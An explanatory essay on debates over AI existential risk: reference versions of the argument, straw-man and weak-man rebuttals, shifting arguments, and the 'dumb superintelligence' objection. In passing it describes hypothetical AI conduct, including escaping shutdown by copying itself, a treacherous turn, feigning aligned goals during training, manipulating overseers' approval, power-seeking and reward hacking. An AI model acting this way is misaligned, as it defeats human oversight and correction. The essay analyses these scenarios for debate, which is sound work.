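# When critics and proponents of AI risk argue over a distorted version of the argument

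## The argument for AI risk and what counts as a degraded version of it

In most public debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "AI risk" means the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. A *proponent* argues that this risk is serious, and a *critic* argues that it is not, or that the case for it fails. Philosophers and AI researchers have written that case out at length, but most people encounter it in an interview or a newspaper column, where it has to fit into a sentence or two. The two sides sometimes end up arguing over this short version instead of the full argument.

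The argument about the off switch is a short example. A critic remarks that if an AI became dangerous, people could just unplug it. A proponent replies that by then it would have copied itself across the internet. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, uses the critic's question as a section heading and includes the proponent's reply among its answers. The Spectator printed the same exchange in a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent proponents. Both sides assume that an AI people can physically switch off is no danger to them, and they argue about whether the machine will be within reach. That assumption is false, and the careful case for AI risk does not need it. The exchange leaves out whether anyone would notice in time that something was wrong, and whether they would be willing to shut down a system that power grids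 or banks had come to depend on. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* goes on to raise both points.

### The misalignment argument

To see what a short version has lost, one needs a long version to hold it against. A *reference version* is the fullest careful statement of an argument by those who hold it. A convenient one for AI risk comes from Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, put the outline together from conversations among people worried about AI and from reading, and then spent the rest of a long essay looking for holes in it. (Who gets to choose the reference version is itself in dispute.) Her outline has three steps. With the last one split in two, it runs:

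1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. Such systems will probably aim at outcomes that humans would rate no better than a universe with nothing in it.
3. Together, such systems would be capable of taking control of the future away from humans.
4. So the future will very likely be bad.

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. "Superintelligence" is a much stronger term for a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-known organisation on the proponents' side, makes its argument about superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) has much the same structure as Grace's outline (goal-oriented behaviour, wrong goals, lethal danger), but it adds an opening premise that AI progress will not stop at human level,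 and it gives human extinction as the expected result.

**Premise 1** is about what kind of system people will build. A goal-directed system steers towards an outcome, while a tool turns an input into an output and its user does the steering. Grace gives three reasons to expect goal-directed systems. They are worth money, because an owner can hand over an objective and skip the planning. Training may produce them unintentionally. And a system with conflicting preferences has some reason to resolve the conflicts, which would make it more consistently goal-directed over time. In 2022 Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems like GPT or DALL-E, which transform inputs and pursue no goals, but that future now seems less plausible. Even Jerry Kaplan, an AI veteran who rejects the end-of-humanity scenarios, treated agents as a different matter from chatbots when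 he spoke to Claire Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

**Premise 2** rests on several separate reasons, and popular versions tend to include only one. Nobody knows how to state what people want in a form that a powerful system could safely optimise, a problem called *value specification*. It is easy to find goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later, such as Grace's example of an AI told to maximise a company's revenue. Even given a good goal, nobody has a reliable way to get a trained system to adopt it. *Misalignment* is the general term for an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. *Reward hacking* is a narrower and more easily observed failure, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task its makers intended.

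The best-known illustration of value specification is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The story easily leads to a *literal-instruction reading* of AI risk, the claim that an AI is dangerous because it will do exactly what it was told without understanding what was meant. Grace's outline includes no such failure of understanding. The reading also omits the problem of getting a goal into a system at all, where the worry is that training has produced a different goal, whatever the instructions were.

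*Misuse*, in which a person uses an AI to do harm that the person intends, is a different risk. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat misuse and accidents as one pathway to extinction and misaligned goals as another, with different assumptions about the capabilities AI must have. Someone could use a chatbot to help make a pathogen even if premises 1 and 2 were both false.

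The argument gets from odd goals to dangerous ones through *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources or staying switched on. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but they would come into conflict if there were not enough energy for both projects. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a misaligned system that is able to disempower humanity has a reason to do so, and therefore will. The step from "has a reason" to "will" can be challenged. Grace points out that she wants some good romance in her life, and that ruling the universe would presumably help a little, but would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. Proponents have to hold that a sufficiently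 capable AI could take power easily enough to make it worthwhile.

**Premise 3** can hold in either of two ways. AI systems might overwhelm humanity rapidly, through very powerful abilities or through an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress accelerates. Or they might come to control the future gradually, by accumulating power and resources faster than people do. *Takeoff* is the period between AI of roughly human level and AI far beyond it, and a "hard" or "fast" takeoff is a short one. Rapid self-improvement is optional in Grace's outline, but Swoboda and colleagues, who reconstruct the argument from the literature, make it a step in the argument, and their last step assumes that it has happened. An objection to fast takeoff therefore weakens their reconstruction much more than it weakens Grace's outline.

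The **conclusion** is vaguer than it looks. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics and proponents alike use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" more or less interchangeably, though the words describe different degrees of harm. Humanity could lose control of AI systems without going extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the existential risk from a given catastrophe as p × (1 − Q), where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity, once in it, still avoids a permanent end. If p is 20% and Q is 90%, the existential risk from that catastrophe is 2%. Someone who argues directly from loss of control to extinction assumes that Q is zero without arguing for it.

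The reference version is a standard for comparison, and it can still have many flaws. Grace came to think that AI risk is a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 evidence review by Rose Hadshar that reached a similar conclusion, that extreme confidence is hard to justify in either direction.

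### Straw men, weak men and shared errors

A *degraded version* is a retelling that drops, adds or strengthens a claim, so that an objection can work against the retelling but not the reference version, or the reverse. Proponents produce these as readily as critics do. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers on AI risk say into chains of reasoning. In one chain, which turned up 14 times among 12 speakers, very capable systems have goals at odds with human welfare, pursue instrumental subgoals and displace humans. This follows Grace's outline fairly closely. In another, which turned up six times among four speakers, AI quickly passes human level, a far more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, humans cannot control it, and catastrophe follows. At least as summarised, this second chain has no premise about the AI's goals, so some good objections don't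 apply to it. For example, a critic who thinks AI goals will turn out close enough to human ones can object to Grace's premise 2, but not to any premise in this chain.

A *straw man* is a position nobody holds, attacked as if someone did. In the conversation with Lehmann, Kaplan dismissed as nonsense the fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up to wipe out humanity. Some members of the public may well fear this, but it is a straw man of what proponents argue. Grace's outline doesn't involve AI systems coming alive or resenting people, and the central argument of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is that the risk need not depend on consciousness or hostility. Kaplan also didn't name anyone who holds the view. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) uses a separate term, "hollow man", for a silly position that a speaker invents and attributes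 to a vaguely defined opponent.

A *weak man* is a poor version of an argument that some people do hold, attacked as if it were the best version. Kim Komando, whose technology show runs on more than 510 American radio stations, told readers that AI does not need to hate anyone to be dangerous, which agrees with the reference version. But *"We'll just unplug it" isn't a plan* (Komando, 2026) illustrates the point with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the workshop because it does exactly what Mickey Mouse told it to do. This is the literal-instruction reading, which people still hold and which circulates widely. A critic may answer that any machine clever enough to threaten humanity would know when to stop, and this is a fair reply to the broom example. It becomes a weak man when the critic concludes that the argument for AI risk fails. Aikin and Casey give a parallel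 from food politics, where people defend local produce on several independent grounds and a critic refutes the one about fuel savings, then dismisses the whole movement as crazy.

The term "weak man" has a slightly different meaning online. The blogger Scott Alexander, who popularised it in Slate Star Codex's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), reserved it for arguments that only a few unrepresentative people hold, according to the definition quoted in *what are the limits of the weak man*. That restriction fits AI risk badly because the broom, though a poor version of the argument, may be the one that most listeners know, so a critic who answers it is not seeking out a fringe view.

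With a straw man or a weak man, one side distorts the argument or picks a weak version of it, and the other side can protest. A *shared error* is a degraded version that both sides take for granted, so neither protests. In the off-switch exchange, for example, the critic offers the wrong criterion for danger, and the proponent tries to meet it instead of rejecting it.

Aikin and Casey caution that improving an argument on someone else's behalf, which they call "iron manning", can also be unfair, because it makes earlier critics look as though they attacked a straw man when they answered exactly what the speaker said. This caution applies to anyone who works with reference versions. If a proponent defends the broom on air, a critic who replies to the broom has understood the proponent correctly, even though Grace's outline shows that the exchange missed something.

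### A test for shared errors

An exchange contains a shared error if it meets three conditions:

1. The version under debate contains a claim that the reference version lacks or states more weakly.
2. The objection depends on that claim.
3. The reply accepts it.

The opening exchange meets all of them. The claim is that an AI endangers people only if they cannot reach its switch. Grace's premise 3 does not include this claim, and on her gradual route AI systems could accumulate power for years while people were still able to unplug them. The critic's objection depends on the claim, because being able to unplug an AI proves little without it. The reply "it will have copied itself" accepts the claim and disputes only where the program is running. With a different reply, the exchange would not have met every condition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) answers the same question by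 citing the speed at which a catastrophe could unfold, society's dependence on the systems, and the chance that people will come to regard switching one off as something like murder. A proponent who answers this way rejects the critic's claim, so any remaining error is the critic's alone.

Many exchanges fail the test because the critic attacks something proponents do believe. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, might make the ideal future one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace objects that human faces could be called fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. An AI that learned human values from examples as well as these systems learn faces might learn them accurately enough. The standard reply, which Grace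 also sets out, is that a system that understood its situation could pretend to have the goals its trainers wanted, so good results in training would reveal little about how far off its real goals were.

This exchange already fails the first condition. Grace disputes the claim that trained systems will end up with disastrously inhuman goals, which is the full-strength version of premise 2. The two sides have found a *crux*, a claim that would change a party's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also criticizes premises that proponents state in print, in this case two of them.

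The second condition keeps honest simplifications from counting as degraded versions. Every short version of the argument leaves something out, but the omission does no harm when the objection works equally well against the short version and the long one. One such objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think it is poorly supported, but its merits don't depend on how carefully anyone states the premises.

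Grace makes an argument from corporations by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in her own outline. Corporations pursue goals that are not quite human goals, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, they should be about to end the world, but hardly anyone thinks they are. This objection is as strong against the full outline as against the bare claim that people are about to build something powerful that has the wrong goals. Proponents of either version can give the obvious answer that corporations consist of people who can restrain them to some extent.

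## Three views of who got the argument wrong

The test for shared errors shows that an exchange has missed the careful argument, but people disagree about whose fault that usually is. Many proponents say critics attack claims that careful writers either never made or gave up long ago. Many critics say proponents did make those claims, and switched to others when the first ones proved hard to defend. A smaller group from both sides says both camps have been arguing over the wrong claim. Each account may be right about some exchanges but not others.

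### The view that critics misread

On this view, proponents had published careful statements of the argument, but the critics didn't read them or stopped reading too early. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* makes this complaint about the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had questioned whether anyone should fund a charity like MIRI. Matthews appealed to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in decision theory in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward and a simple expected-value calculation recommends paying him, however unlikely he is to deliver. Matthews attributed discussion of the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the response, Bostrom's piece links to the original by Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who had presented such offers as an unresolved puzzle and never as a reason to act. MIRI had rejected that way of reasoning years before Matthews wrote.

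Evidence for the charge should be a text that predates the objection, comes from the people the critic set out to answer, and rejects the claim or states it more weakly, as this one does. But such a text shows only what its author believed. If the donors Matthews had in mind really were reasoning from tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, he answered them fairly, whatever Yudkowsky had written. A critic is also less at fault for missing a disavowal that was harder to find, such as one behind a link rather than in the first chapter of a well-known book.

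Critics also complain that readers get their argument wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rival scenario *AI 2027*, wrote a long reply. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered that he had mostly talked past them. Alexander treated AI self-improvement as a crux, but they had hardly discussed it because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, where better technical design can't remove them. They were also puzzled by readers who viewed their essay more favorably after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, since their thesis predicts slow effects on society even if capabilities advance rapidly. They accepted part of the blame, because they thought the word "normal" had misled people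 and that they could have said much more about self-improvement.

### The view that proponents changed the argument

The best evidence for this view comes from people sympathetic to the field. Tom Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. He took Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as the main early statement of the case and found three features in it: the danger comes from the *alignment problem*, the problem of preventing misalignment; AI capabilities jump suddenly instead of rising gradually; and an existential catastrophe is the likely result.

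Three steps in the book's argument depend on the sudden jump:

- One system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control. With gradual progress it would probably have close rivals.
- People cannot solve the alignment problem by trial and error. With gradual progress they could learn from failures in weaker systems.
- The system makes a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it is strong enough to win. With gradual progress, less capable systems would presumably try the same thing and get caught.

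Later arguments dropped some of these features. Grace and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. They argued that if companies deploy advanced AI throughout the economy before anyone solves that problem, human values will slowly lose their influence over the future. This version depends on a gap in ability between AIs and humans, whereas Bostrom's depends on one between the leading AI and its nearest rival. Adamczewski found Christiano and Grace undecided on whether the outcome counted as "existential". Other writers dropped both the jump and the alignment problem, and pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. The newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and it was often unclear which of them motivated people.

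Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, reached a similar verdict on the classic arguments in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He doubted the scenario he called "brain in a box", in which a single system with roughly human abilities appears in a world that has seen little like it. He thought the arguments relied too heavily on abstract concepts and on toy examples, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He also made a point close to Grace's about faces, that machine learning systems can learn things that nobody knows how to specify. He found some of the newer arguments plausible, but nobody had set them out at enough length to evaluate them. Garfinkel still thought working on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

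Garfinkel noted in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he had recorded the interview about a year before its release, so it dates from around the time of Adamczewski's essay. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* responds with 80 minutes of video and objects that an interview is a poor format for criticising texts closely. That seems fair, since a listener can't easily check a spoken remark against the passage it is about.

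Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought the shift in arguments counted slightly against the conclusion. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six distinct arguments for prioritizing AI safety, and wrote that when a field's conclusions stay fixed while its reasons change, this is a warning sign of motivated reasoning. Wei Dai, who had taken part in the early discussions, objected that many of the supposedly new arguments were there from the start. He and others had wanted a single AI in control partly because they expected competition among many AIs to end badly, and that worry doesn't require a sudden jump.

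Ngo replied with three possible explanations. Newcomers might have joined because of the old arguments and then replaced those arguments with new ones, the original proponents might have changed their minds, or readers might have misunderstood the original proponents, who perhaps stressed some beliefs at the expense of others. He counted only the first two as evidence against the importance of AI safety, and he considered that evidence weak. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay suggested another explanation, that some people surely feared misuse in 2010 but the AI safety community didn't yet count them as members.

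So a shift across a whole field doesn't show that any one person retreated. Showing that requires two dated texts by the same author, an earlier one that relies on the simple claim and a later one that omits it, with an objection in between. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, do criticize individuals. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose work, they say, critics expect to destroy the world. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor predicted that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, yet have always maintained that their theory fits the new evidence. Barnett and colleagues say it makes no difference whether the two are reinterpreting old claims or made claims too vague to fail. But the difference matters a lot for deciding who changed position, because someone who made a vague claim, though it may be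 a bad one, has not retreated from anything.

### The view that both sides argued over the wrong claim

This charge needs a different sort of evidence, an exchange in which someone restates the claim and the disagreement turns out to lie elsewhere. The best-documented case involves *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. Their joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. On that definition, both teams broadly agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal at all.

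The two sides still disagreed about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would take a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. AI Futures Project's earlier reply to the normal-technology essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, had already called the disagreement "paradigmatic" and put such a loop two to ten years away. The restatement therefore left a very large dispute unresolved, but that dispute was no longer about the question in the title, whether AI is "normal".

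Other writers make the charge more broadly. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find a "rogue" superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He sees the basic danger as the power that such systems would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across centres on whether AI is about to start rapidly improving itself, and he doubts that this is the right discussion. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says that the usual claims about superintelligence each combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far. If he is right, critics can refute the timetable without refuting the direction, and proponents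 need more than evidence of steady progress to defend the timetable.

Someone who says that both sides are asking the wrong question usually proposes a different one. Nielsen's point about power may be correct, but it is a different argument for existential risk, and a critic answering the misalignment argument makes no mistake by leaving it out. A restated claim can show that both sides were wrong only if it belongs to the argument they were already having. The joint statement meets that standard better than Nielsen or Smith does, because the parties to the dispute wrote the restatement themselves.

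### Choosing the reference version

One objection to the word "degraded" is that it is less neutral than it sounds, because whoever picks the reference version of the argument can decide who wins the dispute. Barnett and colleagues complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to", and settled on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to one. The choice of reference version can change the verdict even on an ordinary objection, such as the claim that AI will improve gradually, so engineers will find and fix problems along the way.

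The objection holds up fairly well against the *earliest* writings, because a sudden jump was prominent in them. Using those writings as the standard also gives critics a target that nobody can quietly rewrite. But as Dai pointed out, the early record contains several arguments, and first attempts are often poor guides to a theory's merits, as Darwin's account of heredity would be for modern biology.

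If critics should be judged against the most cited statement of the argument, presumably *Superintelligence*, then on Adamczewski's reading the critic has attacked one of its premises, which is what critics are supposed to do. The drawback of this standard is that a book can remain the most cited statement long after its defenders have switched to other arguments.

Proponents benefit when critics are judged against the *most careful* statement of the argument. In Grace's outline, humans could lose control gradually, so a critic must also show that people would notice the problems and be able and willing to fix them. But her outline came after the shift that Adamczewski described, so holding earlier critics to it would be the unfair kind of iron manning. People can also disagree about what a careful text assumes. One commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* argued that its conclusions still effectively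 depend on a very fast takeoff.

The remaining version is the *most widely believed* one. If most people imagine a machine that suddenly wakes up and takes over, the objection corrects a real mistake, and a critic can reasonably say that this version deserves its own answer. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the terms people use for AI distort their understanding of it, misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking. He wrote just after President Trump told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it, wins. Legislators act on what they believe, whether or not any philosopher would defend it. Swoboda and colleagues similarly took the critics' popular arguments seriously, reconstructing claims that circulate mainly in the media and that academics had seldom examined. Still, refuting the popular version shows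 only that a law based on it lacks a good reason, not that the risk is small.

The objection about partisan labels is partly right, because "degraded" means nothing without a stated comparison. The right comparison depends on the question. Judging whether a critic was fair should involve the argument the critic claimed to be answering, as it stood at the time, while judging whether catastrophe is likely should involve the strongest version available now. It also helps to check whether a verdict holds when the comparison changes. The verdict on the off-switch exchange does, because neither Bostrom's treacherous turn nor Grace's gradual route requires the switch to be out of reach.

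### Telling revision from evasion

Changing an argument in response to criticism is reasonable, so proponents can't be faulted merely for changing theirs. Yudkowsky himself proposed a standard for how to do it in *Logical Rudeness* (2010). The essay describes someone who defends a conclusion with one reason, switches to a second when the first is challenged, and returns to the first when the second is challenged. It also describes a speaker who makes a strong claim, then retreats to a weaker one without admitting the change. Yudkowsky objects to both because the other person does the work of refuting a claim and gets no acknowledgement, even though neither is necessarily a logical fallacy. He wrote that when he has to withdraw a claim, he tries to do it as "a visible concession".

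Some of Yudkowsky's allies think his side falls short of this. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects reactions to his book with Soares ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, complained that the book's defenders kept switching between saying something was true and saying it would be true even if capabilities rose gradually. The philosopher William MacAskill quoted a related criticism from Christiano, who thinks Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the much stronger claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

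Someone who expects a fast takeoff can legitimately argue that even a slow one would be fatal. This becomes evasive if they raise the slow case only to escape an objection to the fast one, then go back to relying on speed. A reader can check whether the author stated both arguments at the outset, and whether the author returns to the fast-takeoff argument once the critic is no longer responding.

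The clearest sign of an honest revision is that the author says what changed. Ngo later added a note to his post saying that his views had shifted significantly. He wrote that he now saw several of his arguments as parts of a single one and no longer considered another to be an AI safety problem. In the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. A footnote lists their medians when the scenario came out that April as 2028, 2031 and 2031.

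Readers can also check whether a person's confidence changed along with the argument. Suppose someone puts the chance of a sudden jump at 60%, the chance of catastrophe given a jump at 50%, and the chance of catastrophe without one at 10%. The total risk is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. If criticism persuades this person that a jump is only 10% likely, and the other estimates stay the same, the total should fall to 14%. To keep the total at 34%, the person would have to raise the risk without a jump to about 32%, more than three times the earlier figure, and should explain the increase.

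The explanation may be a good one. Ngo credits Beth Barnes with a comparison to people who might have worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built them. They could have had several quite different reasons, some of which would look silly today, and still have been right to worry.

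## Would a superintelligent machine follow instructions literally?

Critics of the idea that a superintelligent machine would follow instructions literally say that a machine too obtuse to understand what people meant could never outwit anyone. Proponents often reply that they never held this idea, but several of their texts do describe a machine without common sense. Most of the texts also make a different claim, that a machine could understand what people meant and still have no reason to act on it. A story about a genie can illustrate either claim, so readers easily confuse the two.

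### Genies, brooms and King Midas

The comparison with magic goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) compared automatic machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the program's definition of victory included survival.

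Wiener's machines pursued a fixed measure of success and had no spoken instructions to misunderstand. They were like the checkers programs of his day, which could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He worried that people would choose the wrong measure, and that the machine would then work too fast for them to step in. The objection that a clever machine wouldn't make such a mistake doesn't answer Wiener, because in his examples the owner makes it.

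Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a device with no understanding, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also make some outcomes more likely than others by giving them a lower chance of a reset. In the essay, the user's mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user shows it her photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Ruling out explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no list of exceptions would make the wish safe, since the user also cares about her health, her state of mind and many other things that nobody would think to mention. In 2024 he added a note insisting that the essay was about the complexity of human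 values, not about what a superintelligence could understand.

The literal reading appears most plainly in a MIRI paper, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012). Muehlhauser and Helm asked readers to imagine a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and enforce throughout the universe whatever moral principles they give it. One of the genie's two main properties is "Literalness", meaning it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". They then made the same claim about a real machine, whose "goal pursuit will not be mediated by what we call 'common sense'". A critic who took this to mean that proponents expected a superintelligence without common sense read it correctly.

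Yet the machines in the paper's own examples aren't confused. If designers define pleasure as the brain activity that makes a sensation pleasant, the machine could use drugs or surgery to produce that activity in people who do nothing but lie on the ground. This would meet the definition, which was a bad one. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* mixes the two claims in its entry on literalness. It first says that a superintelligence will decide according to the mechanisms its designers built, whatever they hoped those mechanisms would do. That is hard to dispute, and it would be true even of a machine that understood its designers perfectly. It then adds that the machine will act only on precise specifications, which is true of only some designs.

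Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, distinguished the claims more clearly in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google. He used the same scene from *Fantasia* as Komando, but turned Mickey Mouse's spell into a computer program. The broom scores a point if the cauldron is full and nothing if it isn't, and it looks for actions with a high expected score. The score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. Because the broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, adding water always raises the expected score a little. If the broom puts the probability at 99.9%, and another bucket would raise it to 99.95%, that bucket adds 0.0005 points, while flooding the workshop loses none. The broom might be able to predict Mickey's horror in detail, but it would keep pouring because his horror doesn't affect the score.

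Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has used the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas to make a similar point. In a passage reproduced on AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he says that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. A route planner scored only on arrival time, for example, would ignore the cost of fuel and speeding fines.

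Popular accounts of Russell's argument tend to leave this out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, introduced his Midas comparison with the example of a household robot that cooks the family cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce such risks, explained in its notes to an interview with Russell that AI today lacks common sense and simply does what people ask. Both accounts describe machines far below superintelligence, and they may be fair descriptions of those machines. But if they are offered as reasons to fear a superintelligence, critics can reply that it would understand what people meant.

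### The "dumb superintelligence" objection

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, made that reply to Yudkowsky in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal system relied on a neural network trained to recognise smiling human faces. If the network also counted tiny smiley-faces as smiles, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard objected that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley-face from a person. Loosemore recounts the exchange in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* and suspects that most lay people would side with Hibbard.

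Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, turned the objection into a full argument. His main target was the story of a machine that is supposed to make people happy and therefore forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. Other people would think a person who proposed this was insane, he wrote, yet proponents call it compatible with superintelligence. At full strength, his case runs roughly as follows:

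1. To overpower humanity, a machine would have to reason well about an enormous range of subjects, people included.
2. That people don't mean a dopamine drip when they ask for happiness is one of the easier things to learn about them, and they would be protesting loudly.
3. A machine that could disregard so much evidence here would presumably disregard it elsewhere, and make equally bad mistakes about weapons or its own circuits.
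4. Such a machine would never have become powerful in the first place.

Loosemore attacked the assumption that a machine, once it has reached a conclusion, cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. He called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argued that an intelligent system would know that its concepts are imprecise and that it often has to cut its searches short for lack of time, so it ought to treat a bizarre conclusion as a sign of error.

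Loosemore also questioned whether a machine would evade its safeguards. Yudkowsky had discussed an AI that checks its plans with its programmers, and worried that it might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why it wouldn't check with them before doing that. This is a good answer to the example, since rewiring someone is also a plan, but it works only if the designers wrote a check that covers every plan and defined approval so that a forced "yes" doesn't count.

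Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, brought the objection to a much larger audience in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and extended it to the machine's designers. He argued that the disaster stories depend on a machine that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what people meant. In his view, they also depend on designers who are gifted enough to build such a machine but give it control of everything without testing it.

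Torres, a scholar of existential risk, went through the book's discussion passage by passage in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* and accused Pinker of attacking straw men. Torres also objected that Pinker had counted Russell among the experts who weren't worried. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, recommended a shorter article by Torres on the same theme in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019). Häggström admired Pinker's earlier books but had come to see a pattern of misleading rhetoric and bad scholarship in the later work.

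Pinker replied that Russell's article had listed reasons for optimism. He also said that Russell was doing what people who spread fear of AI commonly do, which is to first imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have safeguards. Pinker wrote that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, because no complex technology serves one purpose regardless of the consequences, and he pointed out that even his food processor has a safety guard.

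The straw man charge is too strong, because Muehlhauser and Helm had written about a superintelligence without common sense. At worst, Pinker attacked a weak man. But his reply also shifts the question from whether the machine would blunder to whether engineers would build it badly. The guard on a food processor works because its designers know that fingers need protecting. Russell's point about variables applies to any objective that omits something that matters, even one with several terms. YouTube's recommendation algorithm is a real example of a narrow objective used on a large scale. According to 80,000 Hours, it was designed to maximise viewing time, and it reportedly nudged users towards extreme political views. That counts against Pinker's claim that nobody builds such things, though the harm fell far short of catastrophe and the company could still change the algorithm.

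### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Proponents had worked out their standard answer to the dumb superintelligence objection by 2013. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's paper, opens with a short version. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would listen to the protests, update its beliefs and realise that its programmers now regarded the goal they gave it as a mistake. But it "just won't care", because they programmed it to make people happy, not to do what its programmers want.

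In the fuller version, a person imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and getting a disaster. He reasons that if the machine didn't understand him or lacked the power to do as he asked, it wasn't superintelligent, and if it hated him, someone must have built it to hate. He concludes that the disaster can't happen. But he has overlooked a machine that understands him, has the power to help and doesn't hate him, and that acts on some other goal.

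A superintelligence would have to be very good at understanding people, but it wouldn't necessarily be motivated to help them. It could have an accurate picture of what a speaker wants without ranking outcomes by how well they satisfy the speaker. An advertiser, for example, may know that a customer is desperate to give up smoking and use that knowledge to sell him cigarettes.

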